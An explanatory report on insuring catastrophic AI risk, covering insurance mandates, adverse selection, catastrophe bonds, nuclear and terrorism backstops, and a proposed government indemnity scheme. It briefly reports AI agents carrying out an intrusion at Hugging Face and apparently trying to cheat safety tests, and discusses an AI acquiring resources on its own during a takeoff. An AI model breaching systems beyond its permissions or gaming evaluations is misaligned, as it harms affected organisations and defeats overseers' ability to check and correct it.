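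Fear for a shared reputation can lead an industry to keep information from the public as well as to police itself. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the company that built the reactor, and the case began to reveal embarrassing facts about both. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they did.

AI developers would find it harder to copy this system, because they compete much more directly than American utilities did. Utilities mostly served their own regions, so a plant owner could share a safety lesson without losing customers to the company that learned from it. AI developers sell to the same customers, and an inspector who understood one company's training methods would have information its rivals badly want.

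### Two kinds of mandate

Trout compares two ways of making AI insurance compulsory:

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy it | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, mostly small | Specific catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | No exclusions for dangers such as infrastructure failure or biological weapons |
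| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including captives | Financially strong insurers, but no captives |

He expects a broad insurance mandate to achieve little. Insurers would compete for customers, learn mainly from claims, and exclude the worst dangers. Developers already have a commercial reason to fix the small failures that the policies would cover, because a chatbot that gives bad advice loses customers. That reason is weaker for a power cut caused by an AI system, because the people it kills may never have been customers. His comparison concerns accident prevention, though, and a broad mandate could do more to compensate people for common harms.

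The narrow version would exceed the $500 million or so that he expects insurers to offer. He wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, and to threaten them with a compulsory pool if they don't. Insurance companies would have to cover the developers together through this pool, known as a joint underwriting association. He expects the pool to charge more than a mutual and do less to reduce losses. Either way, one insurer would cover all the leading developers and have enough at stake to study the danger before a catastrophe.

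The deep mandate's $2 billion limit is small compared with the richest developers' assets. It is less than 1% of the $237 billion that Anthropic has after its share sales. Without insurance, Anthropic would pay a $2 billion loss itself. If it faced a 0.5% annual chance of such a loss and could halve that chance, the precaution would save it $5 million a year on average. Compulsory insurance would remove this incentive, and even a perfectly priced premium discount would only restore it.

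The discount would also be too small to influence a company of that size. In the earlier example of a $2 billion policy with full collateral, the premium was $130 million. Halving the 0.5% risk would reduce it to $125 million. The mandate's power would come mainly from the insurer's right to refuse cover. A developer could not legally operate without the compulsory insurance, so the insurer would in effect be licensing developers.

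It isn't clear that either of Trout's proposed insurers would refuse to cover a developer. A mutual that refused would be stopping one of its owners from working. Governments usually create compulsory pools because nobody else will provide cover, so a pool that turned developers away would defeat its usual purpose. For inspections to matter, legislators would need to specify when the insurer must refuse cover and let a public regulator enforce the decision.

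Trout would ban captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. Alphabet or Microsoft could otherwise satisfy the mandate by paying premiums to its own subsidiary. That would create little moral hazard, because the parent would still bear the loss. But the parent could overrule the captive's inspectors, so the captive would not curb the parent's overconfidence or its wish to stay ahead of competitors.

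Governments might leave safety to the insurer and never develop their own expertise. Trout takes this danger seriously but points out that private and public regulation can support each other, as they did with airbags and nuclear power. The nuclear example suggests that a mandate should come with a capable public regulator, not replace one.

### Racing and overconfident founders

Trout argues that competing developers neglect research into rare catastrophes because it doesn't reliably help them win customers. He cites reports of companies rushing tests for dangerous abilities or running them after release. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. These are signs of neglect, but they don't measure how much of it is caused by competition.

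Premiums can do little to slow a race between AI developers. In the earlier example, a three-month pause that let competitors get ahead would cost Anthropic's shareholders $55 billion, and no insurer would offer a discount of that size. An insurer that covered every leading developer could instead require all of them to pause or adopt the same safeguard, so that none fell behind the others. It could not slow a foreign developer outside the scheme, which might be the competitor the insured developers fear most.

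A reason to prefer a compulsory pool over a mutual is that a mutual would be owned by the competing developers it insures. Trout argues that insurers can set a minimum standard of safety partly because they don't care which customer wins, which is true of outside insurers but not of a mutual's owners. A developer that was behind might vote for strict rules to slow the leader, and the leader might vote against them whatever the danger. Trout prefers a mutual because its members have the expertise, and suggests that they could lend it engineers, as nuclear companies do. A pool could borrow engineers too, although those engineers would still be inspecting their employers' rivals.

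Sharing claims might not give members much reason to police each other either. Suppose five developers split each $2 billion claim equally, and each has a 0.5% chance a year of causing one. Each member can expect to pay $8 million a year for accidents at the other four. But if each of those accidents also cut 10% from the value of a member worth $1 trillion, that member's expected loss would be $2 billion a year. The shared reputation that Trout emphasises would then be a far stronger motive than the shared claims, but it could also lead members to hide problems, as at Three Mile Island.

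Insurance has a better chance of correcting overconfidence. Suppose the founder of the firm in the opening example thinks the annual chance of disaster is 0.2%, when it is really 2%, and that the precaution would halve it. The founder would value the precaution at only $1 million, so an uninsured firm would refuse to spend $3 million on it. An insurer that knows the true figures can offer a $5 million discount for taking the precaution, and the founder will accept without changing their mind about the danger. Overconfident people also tend to buy too little insurance, which is an argument for making it compulsory.

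Trout adds that the developer who moves fastest is likely to be the one who most underestimates the risk. The same applies to insurers. If five insurers put the chance of a disaster at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%, the first can offer the lowest price, and an overconfident founder will probably choose it. With a single insurer, founders couldn't shop around, but everyone would depend on that insurer's judgment.

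Insurers would also have to update that judgment as the technology changes. Trout and colleagues recommend regular tests and simulated attacks during the policy year, with help from the companies that host the models. OpenAI's agents developed the behaviour behind the Hugging Face intrusion more than two months before the break-in, so an inspector with access to their records might have caught it in time, but an annual inspection could easily have missed it. In a takeoff that lasted a week, even a monthly inspection would probably come too late, so an insurer would have to set its conditions beforehand, such as requiring a developer to stop and report if its AI began to speed up research beyond an agreed rate.

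## Adverse selection when developers know more than insurers

Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier buyers to take out insurance when the insurer can't tell them from safer ones. It's easy to confuse with moral hazard, because in both cases insured firms can have more accidents than uninsured ones. Moral hazard is a problem of hidden action, such as a developer cancelling a safety test because it has insurance. Adverse selection is a problem of hidden type, in which the firm was already more dangerous and bought the policy partly for that reason, as when a developer buys insurance because a safety test went badly.

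### How careful firms leave

Suppose half of all developers are careful and have a 1% chance each year of a $1 billion loss, while the other half are risky and have a 5% chance. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are invented, except where a source supplies them.) If a policy covers the whole loss, the average expected claim is $30 million a year, and an insurer that can't tell the two groups apart must charge at least that much to cover its claims. Careful firms would pay at most $20 million, so they leave, and the premium rises to $50 million because only risky firms remain. The careful firms then go without cover that they value at $20 million and that would cost an insurer only $10 million in expected claims.

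Adverse selection doesn't always drive firms out of the insurance pool. If no more than a quarter of the firms were risky, the pooled premium would be $20 million or less and everyone would stay.

With more kinds of firm, the market can shrink in stages. For example, five firms might face a 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% chance of a $1 billion loss, with each willing to pay $4 million more than its own expected loss. If insurers charge the average expected loss of $30 million, the two safest firms leave, which raises the average to $40 million. The third then leaves, the price rises to $45 million, the fourth leaves, and only the riskiest firm remains, paying $50 million. Einav and Finkelstein (2011), in *Selection in Insurance Markets*, call this a death spiral and cite a health plan for Harvard University's employees as a real case.

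CSIS thinks insurers are now excluding AI from ordinary business policies because of adverse selection, which is probably part of the reason. But an insurer that feared only adverse selection would want to keep customers who could prove they were careful. The broadest exclusions apply to everyone, which fear of correlated losses explains better.

### Sorting customers by deductible

Insurers can sometimes get customers to reveal how risky they are by offering a choice of policies. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, showed how this works when insurers compete. One policy covers the whole loss at a high price. The other is cheap but has a large deductible, which is the part of a loss the customer bears before the policy pays. Risky firms expect to pay the deductible more often, so they are more willing to pay the higher price to avoid it.

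To put numbers on this, suppose that bearing a loss costs a firm the expected loss plus an allowance for risk, and that the allowance grows with the square of the amount the firm bears. For the whole $1 billion, the allowance is $10 million for a careful firm, which matches the $20 million it would pay for full cover, and $50 million for a risky one. The annual cost of each choice, including the premium, is then:

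| | Full cover for $50 million | $580 million deductible, for $4.2 million | No cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful firm | $50 million | $13.4 million | $20 million |
| Risky firm | $50 million | $50 million | $100 million |

If the cheap policy has a deductible slightly above $580 million, careful firms choose it, risky firms choose full cover, and each policy breaks even. But careful firms have to bear more than half of any loss to show that they are careful. Full cover would cost them $10 million if insurers could recognise them. Because insurers can't, each careful firm is $3.4 million a year worse off, and the risky firms gain nothing.

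Even this arrangement can fail when few firms are risky. If only one firm in twenty were risky, an insurer could offer everyone full cover for $12 million, and both kinds of firm would prefer that to their existing policies. A rival could then attract the careful firms by offering slightly less cover at a lower price, leaving the first insurer with risky firms whose expected claims exceed their premiums. Rothschild and Stiglitz concluded that a competitive market may have no stable set of policies.

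Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later found that a stable outcome always exists if insurers and customers can choose what to disclose. In that outcome, everyone buys the same basic policy, and risky customers secretly buy extra cover from other insurers. An insurer can therefore infer how risky a customer is from their choice of deductible only if it knows that nobody else is covering the deductible.

### How frontier AI differs from the model

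Rothschild and Stiglitz assumed that insurers could spread their risks over many customers and noted that their model does not apply to dangers like nuclear war. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI, so an insurer would negotiate with each separately.

Bargaining doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a single insurer makes an offer to one developer, which is equally likely to be careful or risky. Either kind would accept $20 million, but the insurer would lose $10 million on average. Only a risky developer would accept $100 million, and the insurer would then expect to make $50 million. The insurer will therefore ask for close to $100 million, and a careful developer will go uninsured unless it can prove it is careful.

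Developers may disclose what they know about their risks if they can prove it to insurers. A developer with good test results has a strong reason to show them, so the insurer can treat silence as a bad sign. This works only if the insurer knows that the tests exist and can trust the results.

Insurers also learn little from deductibles about how careful the richest and poorest developers are. A deductible of $580 million is about a quarter of 1% of the $237 billion that Anthropic has after its share sales, so a company that rich could accept it without being especially careful. A start-up with $100 million of assets could accept it too, because it could never pay more than $100 million. Deductibles work best for companies that could pay them but would suffer badly from doing so.

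Some evidence suggests that developers differ in ways insurers would struggle to see. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several companies' models. The results varied widely even though the models were similar in age and ability, apparently because their safeguards differed. The experiment also suggests that outsiders can detect some of these differences with the right test.

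Adverse selection can occur even if developers don't know their exact chance of disaster. Rothschild and Stiglitz give the example of drivers who sometimes drink too much. These drivers know that drinking makes accidents more likely, though not by how much in their own case, and that is enough to affect which policy they choose. Similarly, a developer might know only that its latest model did worse than the previous one on a test of obedience.

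Information that nobody at a company has noticed can't affect its decision to buy insurance. An insurer reading OpenAI's records before the Hugging Face intrusion might have spotted some of the warning signs that the company missed. OpenAI's choice of policy would not have revealed them.

A developer's risk can also change after it buys a policy. Suppose a company with a 1% annual chance of causing a $1 billion disaster buys a one-year policy in January for $10 million, and in May it releases a model that raises the annual rate to 5%. The expected loss over the year is then about $37 million. If the company was already planning the release in January, it bought the policy knowing that the price was too low. The insurer could insist on a new price for each new model, but the developer might describe a major change as a routine update. A clause that applies only to public releases would also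 miss models used internally, including those used for AI research, which could be the most dangerous ones in a takeoff.

### When the cautious buy and the reckless don't

Insurance can also attract the safest customers. A cautious person may drive carefully and buy plenty of cover, while an overconfident one does neither. Economists call this advantageous selection. Einav and Finkelstein report that researchers have found it in some markets and adverse selection in others.

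Suppose one developer has a 1% chance of disaster, but its founder believes the chance is 3%. A second developer has a 5% chance, but its founder believes it is 0.5%. If a $1 billion policy costs $15 million, the first founder buys it and the second doesn't. The insurer expects to pay out only $10 million, so its business looks profitable, but the more dangerous developer is uninsured.

Trout says it is unclear whether this pattern applies to firms. It's at least plausible for AI developers, given his view that start-up founders tend to be overconfident. The pattern would also change the effect of compulsory insurance. If both developers had to pay the same $30 million, the cautious one would subsidise the reckless one by $20 million a year. Trout warns of this kind of transfer, though with liability insurance, the people the reckless developer might injure would also benefit, because they'd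 be more likely to be compensated.

If firms that buy more cover have more accidents than otherwise similar firms, the cause could be adverse selection or moral hazard. Price changes can help to separate the two. When premiums rise for a reason unrelated to customers' risk, such as investors wanting a higher return, some firms will drop their cover. Accident records from when all the firms were insured point to adverse selection if the firms that left had fewer accidents than those that stayed, and to advantageous selection if they had more. A new mandate offers a similar test because it brings in firms that had chosen not to buy, although their behaviour may change once they have cover.

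None of these tests would work with only five developers and a disaster that has never happened. They might work on the thousands of businesses that use AI, if someone recorded incidents at uninsured firms as well as insured ones. But the results might not apply to the developers, whose founders and finances are very different.

### The winner's curse

The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated what the prize was worth. This is called the winner's curse, and insurers face a version of it because customers usually choose the lowest price. Suppose the true chance of a $1 billion loss is 2%, and each insurer's estimate is equally likely to be 1%, 2% or 3%. Each insurer is right on average. But if five insurers make independent estimates and each charges the expected loss its estimate implies, there is an 87% chance that at least one estimates 1%. The winning premium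 averages about $11 million, while the true expected loss is $20 million.

Experienced insurers can protect themselves by charging more when estimates are likely to differ. Trout thinks their dislike of ambiguity may be a habit they learned for this reason. If so, charging extra when probabilities are disputed is more sensible than it first appears, even for a single large bet. But insurers learn such habits by losing money, and they have had no losses from AI catastrophes to learn from.

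Developers face a similar problem, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose launching a system is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below 1.5%, and the true chance is again 2%. A single developer with the same spread of estimates would wrongly launch it a third of the time. With five developers, at least one would launch it 87% of the time.

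An insurer can act as a second check on that decision. Suppose no developer can launch without insurance, and insurers refuse to cover anything that they think has a 2% chance of disaster or more:

| Who must approve | Chance of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|
| Nobody but the developer | 87% |
| Any one of five competing insurers | 75% |
| One insurer with its own estimate | 29% |
| Any insurer that relies on the developer's estimate | 87% |

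This is an argument for having a single insurer, or for having insurers share their estimates before bidding. More importantly, it shows that an insurer adds little protection unless its information is independent of the developer's.

### What a developer could still hide

Compulsory purchase stops careful firms from leaving, but the insurer still can't tell which firms are careful. Einav and Finkelstein describe a textbook case in which a mandate always makes buyers better off as a group, assuming no loading (the part of the premium above expected claims). If investors had to put up the full $1 billion and wanted an extra 6%, cover for a careful developer would cost $70 million a year, but the developer values it at $20 million. The mandate would then have to be justified by protecting victims and preventing accidents, which the textbook calculation leaves out. A developer could also move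 its riskiest work into a company too small for the mandate to cover.

Trout and colleagues note that customers often answer insurers' questionnaires wrongly, through misunderstanding or dishonesty. Laws that require reporting can help narrow this information gap. According to CSIS, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 gives developers of the most advanced models 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. A developer could still argue that an incident was not critical, or avoid running tests whose results it would have to reveal. An insurer can prevent the second problem by requiring specific tests, but it has to know which tests matter.

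Outside audits make it riskier for developers to give insurers false answers. How much an audit reveals depends on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor can see. CSIS points out that Illinois and New York require developers to obtain audits but don't license the auditors or set standards for their independence. Connecticut will license up to five verification organisations in a voluntary pilot from July 2027, and courts will be able to give some weight to their findings.

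A bill in Ohio would go further by presuming that a verified system's developer is not liable for the risks that the verifier checked. Injured people could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of misconduct, such as lying to the verifier or concealing dangers discovered later. CSIS considers the bill a model for other states, in a report sponsored by Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea. The penalty for concealment is useful, but the presumption could weaken the insurer's interest in safety, because it would reduce claims without reducing harm. A developer could also replace a model with another version shortly after an audit.

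Insurers can use evaluation scores to adjust the premium to the particular system. Trout and colleagues recommend larger discounts for developers that give evaluators deeper access. They report that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports. A discount of that size might not be enough for AI developers. Taking 40% off a $50 million premium leaves $30 million, which a careful firm in the opening example would still refuse to pay.

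Larger discounts would give developers more reason to manipulate the scores. Suppose a dangerous model passes a test half the time. A developer that runs the test five times and reports only the best result has a 97% chance of reporting a pass. It could also train the model on questions like those in the test, which might improve the score without making the model safer. Insurers can run the tests themselves, keep the questions secret and count every attempt. Even then, the model might cheat without the developer's help, as OpenAI's agents apparently tried to do at Hugging Face.

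The organisation that sets the test may also have mixed motives. AIUC writes a safety standard, AIUC-1, and requires certification for its insurance. It has reason to want a standard that predicts losses, but also one that enough customers can pass.

Incident databases would help insurers estimate how often AI systems fail and what the failures cost. CSIS proposes a voluntary, anonymous system modelled on the one that American pilots use to report near misses, alongside compulsory reports of severe incidents. Anonymity encourages honesty, but insurers could use the voluntary reports only to set the average premium, not to tell which developers should pay less. Because there are so few leading developers, insurers might also guess who had filed a report, and a developer that expected this could omit identifying details or not report at all.

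## Catastrophe bonds and the state as carriers of the largest losses

When a loss is too large for private insurers, someone with more money has to pay it, or the victims go uncompensated. Investors worldwide own far more than insurers do, and catastrophe bonds let them take on part of the risk. Governments can also promise to pay, as the United States has for terrorism and, within limits, for some nuclear accidents.

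### A catastrophe bond from issue to payout

Suppose a developer wants $300 million of cover for three years. (This section's worked examples use invented numbers, except where a source supplies them.) The developer sets up a separate company (a special purpose vehicle), which sells $300 million of bonds to hedge funds and other professional investors. The company puts the money in Treasury bills. The bills earn 4% a year and the developer adds 12%, so the investors receive 16%, or $48 million a year. If nothing goes wrong, they also get their $300 million back at the end of the three years.

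The contract defines a trigger, the event that makes the bond pay out. If that event happens, some or all of the $300 million goes towards the developer's losses.

Setting all this money aside at the start is expensive. If the chance of a total loss is 2% a year, the chance over three years is about 5.9%, and the developer can expect to receive about $18 million and pay about $106 million, about six times as much. In the earlier premium formula, K equals the whole limit, so each year the developer pays 2% of the limit for expected losses and 10% for the use of investors' capital.

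### The AI Frontiers proposal

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers sponsor bonds like this one. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that rises if its safety practices are poor. An independent "Catastrophic Risk Index", based on safety tests from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, would determine the surcharge. Regulators could also require a minimum amount of cover as a condition of a developer's licence.

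The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and payments of 10% to 14%. Five developers each paying $10 million a year would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. The market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, according to AI Frontiers. Even $5 billion is about 2% of the $237 billion Anthropic has after its share sales.

At this scale, the surcharge would give developers little reason to become safer. A bad score that doubled a developer's $10 million payment would cost it an extra $10 million a year. By AI Frontiers' own account, the leading developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. A much larger compulsory bond would make the surcharge matter more, but it would also give developers more reason to manipulate the tests.

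### What the price would reveal

AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest that a catastrophe was more likely than developers or regulators had assumed.

This is weak evidence, because investors could refuse for many other reasons. They might not trust the trigger or want an unfamiliar product. A successful sale would be hard to interpret too. If investors accept a payment of 12%, they may see a 2% chance of loss and want an extra 10% for bearing it, or see an 8% chance and want only an extra 4%.

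Investors have reason to demand a high return on AI catastrophe bonds, because an AI disaster would probably cut the price of technology shares on the same day. A hurricane hardly affects the stock market, so a hurricane bond can lose money while the rest of an investor's portfolio does well. AI Frontiers points out that investors could offset the fall in technology shares by betting against them. But that bet loses money whenever the shares rise, and investors would want the developer to cover the cost.

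Investors may also decide that learning much about the risk isn't worth the cost. An investor who owns $10 million of the bond and discovers that the annual chance of loss is 4%, not 2%, can avoid an extra expected loss of $200,000 a year. A proper study of a developer's models and safeguards could easily cost more. Trout and colleagues similarly object that developers know far more than investors and that someone still has to pay for a costly assessment before the bond goes on sale. They estimate that catastrophe bonds make up only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market.

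Comparing the prices of two developers' bonds would be more informative than looking at one alone. If the bonds have the same trigger, size and length, investors' general dislike of AI risk should add about the same amount to both returns. A market return of 15% on one and 12% on the other would then suggest a difference of about three percentage points in the annual chance of loss. However, under AI Frontiers' plan, the index would set part of each developer's payment, and investors who disagreed with the index could show it only by paying more or less for the bond.

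### Triggers that miss the loss

AI Frontiers describes three kinds of trigger. A court judgment against the developer would be accurate, but victims could wait years for it while investors' money stayed locked up. A measurable event, such as a power cut of a certain size, would be much faster. A threshold for AI losses across the industry would avoid arguments over which developer was responsible, but would make careful developers share the cost of losses caused by careless ones.

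A measurable event can be a poor match for the actual harm. Insurers call this basis risk. Suppose the $300 million bond pays out in full if an AI system leaves at least one million homes without electricity for 24 hours:

| Event | Harm | Payout |
|---|---|---|
| Two million homes lose power for two days | $2 billion | $300 million |
| Two million homes lose power for 20 hours | $800 million | Nothing |
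| Hospitals across the country lose their records | $3 billion | Nothing |
| One million homes lose power for a day in mild weather | $50 million | $300 million |

In the last case the bond pays six times the harm, so the developer could profit from its own accident. A broader trigger, such as any AI disaster that costs more than $1 billion, would match the payout to the harm better but would bring back disputes about what AI caused and how much damage it did.

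AI Frontiers suggests combining two triggers. A measurable technical failure would move the money into escrow, and a court would later confirm who was liable before anyone received it. This would prevent a large payout for a harmless event, but it would be slow, and it would not help the hospitals because the first trigger would never occur.

A good trigger for a sudden takeoff would be especially hard to write because nobody knows what form the first serious harm would take. One example from AI Frontiers is a trigger that is met when an AI system gains access to more than a certain amount of resources on its own. The developer might hold most of the evidence that this had happened. It would want to show investors that the trigger had been met, but it might also want to hide the same facts from regulators.

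### Three layers for nuclear accidents

When private insurers would not cover the early nuclear plants at an affordable price, Congress stepped in with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which also limited the industry's liability. For large commercial reactors, the system works like this:

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Second | Owners of all 95 participating reactors, after an accident | About $15 billion, or $15.8 billion with a surcharge |
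| Above both | Nobody automatically; Congress decides | No set amount |

The first layer is cheap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average 2025 premium for a single-reactor site at about $1.1 million. Owners pay for the second layer only if an accident causes more than $500 million in damage to the public. Each owner then owes up to $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened, plus a surcharge of up to 5% if the total doesn't cover the damage.

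This avoids the cost of setting aside $15 billion in advance, but it makes payment slower. An owner has to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year for one accident, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. Owners must also show every year that they could pay. If an owner doesn't pay after an accident, federal regulations (eCFR) allow the Commission to pay on the owner's behalf, recover the money, and suspend the owner's licence if the owner can afford to repay but doesn't.

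Accounts differ on what happens above the second layer. Trout and colleagues describe a third layer that the government pays, and CSIS says that the federal government backs the first two. Official sources describe a much weaker commitment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the industry's liability is capped at about $16.3 billion. Congress must approve any further payment, and the act specifies no source of funds. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says only that Congress is committed to deciding whether more relief is necessary.

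Reactor owners therefore have firm protection above the limit, but the victims don't. The law does promise federal money in some other cases. For reactors below 100 megawatts, the government pays for harm above the owner's required insurance, up to a combined total of $560 million. It also covers contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear facilities, for up to $16.6 billion per accident.

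The Congressional Research Service cites damages to the public of more than $90 billion from the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, where three reactors released radioactive material. A similar American accident would have a liability limit of about $47.8 billion, because each reactor would count separately. Congress would have to decide whether to pay the other $42 billion or more.

No American accident has come close. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal costs, out of $140 million of available private cover. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses straight away and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. This is good evidence that the first layer can compensate people quickly after a fairly small accident, but the second layer has never been used.

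Critics call the liability limit a subsidy, while supporters reply that victims have a secure source of money at little cost to taxpayers. The size of the subsidy depends mostly on the chance of a very large accident. Suppose an accident at one reactor does $90 billion of harm, leaving about $74 billion above the limit. If the annual chance of such an accident is one in 100,000 per reactor, the expected uncovered harm is about $740,000 per reactor each year. At one in 10,000, it is $7.4 million, several times the private premium.

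Some of that harm would go uncompensated even without a legal limit, because an owner facing a $90 billion bill would probably go bankrupt. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, uses this point to defend a similar cap for AI developers. Developers would be strictly liable for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Nobody else in the supply chain would be liable, and insurance would be compulsory. He thinks that raising the cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less work without making them more careful.

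That argument depends on the cap being well above what a developer could pay. It probably was in 2024, but Anthropic now has $237 billion. A $200 billion cap would let it keep $37 billion after a disaster that might otherwise have taken everything.

Copying the second layer would also be harder for AI. With five developers instead of 95 reactors, each would owe $3 billion to raise $15 billion. The richest could pay that from their current funds. But after a reactor accident, most other plants can keep selling electricity and pay from that income, whereas an AI catastrophe might lead the government to shut down every leading developer, or investors to abandon them all at once.

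### Terrorism insurance after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers began to exclude terrorism, which they had mostly covered at no extra charge. Many building projects stopped because banks required insurance for their loans (Insurance Journal, *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee*, 2026). Airlines had similar trouble meeting their lenders' terms.

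The 2001 attacks cost the United States roughly $150 billion, of which Trout and colleagues attribute only $14 billion to loss of life and $42 billion to property damage. Most of the total was lost economic output, which they attribute mainly to fear, though they say insurers made it worse by retreating from the market. They warn that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could, in the worst case, reduce economic output by several trillion dollars. That would be at least twenty times the direct damage, whereas the total loss in 2001 was less than three times the direct damage. The attacks are therefore weak evidence for such a large multiple, although the warning may still be right because many more businesses could depend on AI.

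Congress responded late in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, but businesses don't have to buy it, as InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026) notes. After a large attack, each insurer first pays a deductible based on its premiums, and the government then pays most of the rest. Suppose an insurer collects $500 million in premiums, has a deductible of 20% of that amount and must pay a fifth of any losses above the deductible. If an attack produces $1.1 billion of claims on its policies, the insurer pays the first $100 million and a fifth of the remaining $1 billion, which is $200 million. The government pays the other $800 million.

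The government charges nothing in advance for this promise. After a smaller attack, however, the Treasury must recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on later commercial insurance, as Carpenter and colleagues explain. The programme then works mostly like a loan to the industry that policyholders repay. After the largest attacks, taxpayers could bear the cost permanently.

The programme did restore the market, but insurers still seem to depend on it. When it lapsed briefly in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had already filed with regulators took effect automatically. *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office, says this made cover effectively unavailable across the country. Crapo wants to extend the programme, so he has reason to stress the danger of a lapse. But insurers would have had little reason to prepare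 those exclusions if they had been confident they could carry the risk themselves.

The US terrorism risk insurance programme has never had to pay a claim, according to *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (Office of Congressman Mike Flood, 2026). In June 2026, the House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 to extend it from the end of 2027 to 2034.

Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and say there is evidence that it has created moral hazard, citing a 2011 study by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky. Since the programme has never paid out, any such evidence must come from how insurers and businesses behave before an attack. Moral hazard would probably be greater with AI, because a developer decides how to train, test and release its own systems, while the owner of an office tower can improve its security but has little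 influence over whether terrorists attack.

### Trout's compulsory indemnity scheme

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that the government cover AI developers' liability for disasters too large to insure privately. Any developer whose training run used more than a set amount of computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of its algorithms, would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each run. Trout prefers this to supporting insurers because the government could then influence developers directly.

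The government would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be and survey experts on how likely it was. The survey would include the developers, who may know things that officials don't. Their answers could reflect that knowledge without revealing technical secrets.

Nobody can check the experts' answers against a record of past disasters, so Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

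For example, suppose 100 experts estimate the chance that a planned training run will lead to a disaster costing $500 billion. To keep it simple, they choose from three answers. The government pays a $10,000 bonus for each doubling of an answer's actual share over its predicted share, and charges a penalty on the same scale if the share is lower than predicted:

| Estimated chance | Predicted share | Actual share | Bonus or penalty for each expert |
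|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60% | 45% | -$4,150 |
| 0.5% | 30% | 35% | +$2,220 |
| 2% | 10% | 20% | +$10,000 |

The experts don't know the actual shares when they answer, so they can't just choose the answer that will score best. They have reason to answer honestly because people reasonably treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the chance is 2% will probably expect more people to give that answer than an expert who believes it is 0.1% would. The first expert therefore expects the group to underestimate how common the 2% answer is, and has reason to give it. This works only if the expert believes that enough of the others are answering honestly.

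The average estimate is 0.62%, so the fee would be 0.62% of $500 billion, or $3.1 billion. The 20% of experts who answered 2% account for about $2 billion of that. The scoring method gives them a reason to answer honestly, but their answers could still be wrong.

Developers can gain far more by lying than they lose in bonuses. If one of the 2% answers came from the developer planning the run, switching to 0.1% would cut its fee by $95 million and cost it only about $14,000 in bonuses. Trout suggests making the bonuses much larger or ignoring a developer's answer when setting its own fee. Ignoring the answer is cheaper, but it could give developers a reason to exaggerate the danger, because a high answer would raise only their competitors' fees. Trout would also fine collusion, reward whistleblowers, and make sure most of the experts had no stake in the result.

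The fee also has to fall when a particular developer becomes safer. Trout criticises the fees that nuclear plants once paid for government indemnity because they depended only on a plant's maximum power output. An owner could lower the fee by designing a smaller plant, but not by running it more carefully. Trout wants the fee for AI to depend on the computing power used in training, and his sample question for experts is how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount. Unless the experts also judged each developer's safeguards, his scheme would have much the same flaw.

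A takeoff would cause two further problems. Trout suggests running the survey about once a year and fixing the fees until the next one, but the estimates could be out of date within weeks if AI began to speed up its own development. There might also be no new training run to charge for if the speedup came from many copies of an existing model doing research.

### When the fee becomes a tax

The fee for a $500 billion disaster buys coverage, because the government can borrow or raise taxes to pay the victims. It couldn't pay anyone after human extinction, and Trout acknowledges that governments are judgment-proof in that case.

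Suppose the experts see a one-in-100-million chance that a training run will cause extinction. At $10 million per life for eight billion people, the expected harm is $800 million. The government could charge the developer that amount, but the expected payout would be zero, so the charge would be a tax. Economists call a tax equal to the harm an activity does to others a Pigouvian tax, and Trout says his own scheme can also be seen as one.

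Like any charge paid beforehand, the tax can still give the developer a reason to reduce the risk. The government could also spend all of the money on prevention, because it wouldn't need to save any for future claims. For disasters that people would survive, spending the fees now would leave taxpayers to cover the claims later.

Trout wants to use the money to support safety research, with a matching method called quadratic financing. It favours projects that many developers are willing to support. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing. The method could help fund research that benefits every developer but that none wants to pay for alone. The government would have to prevent one company from posing as four, and several from agreeing to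 back each other's projects.

### Bailouts and charity hazard

A government that offers no backstop may still end up paying. Voters will expect help after a disaster, and officials may not want to let an important company fail. Economists call it charity hazard when people take less care or buy less insurance because they expect this help. For example, someone might leave a house in a flood zone uninsured because the government helped the neighbours after the last flood.

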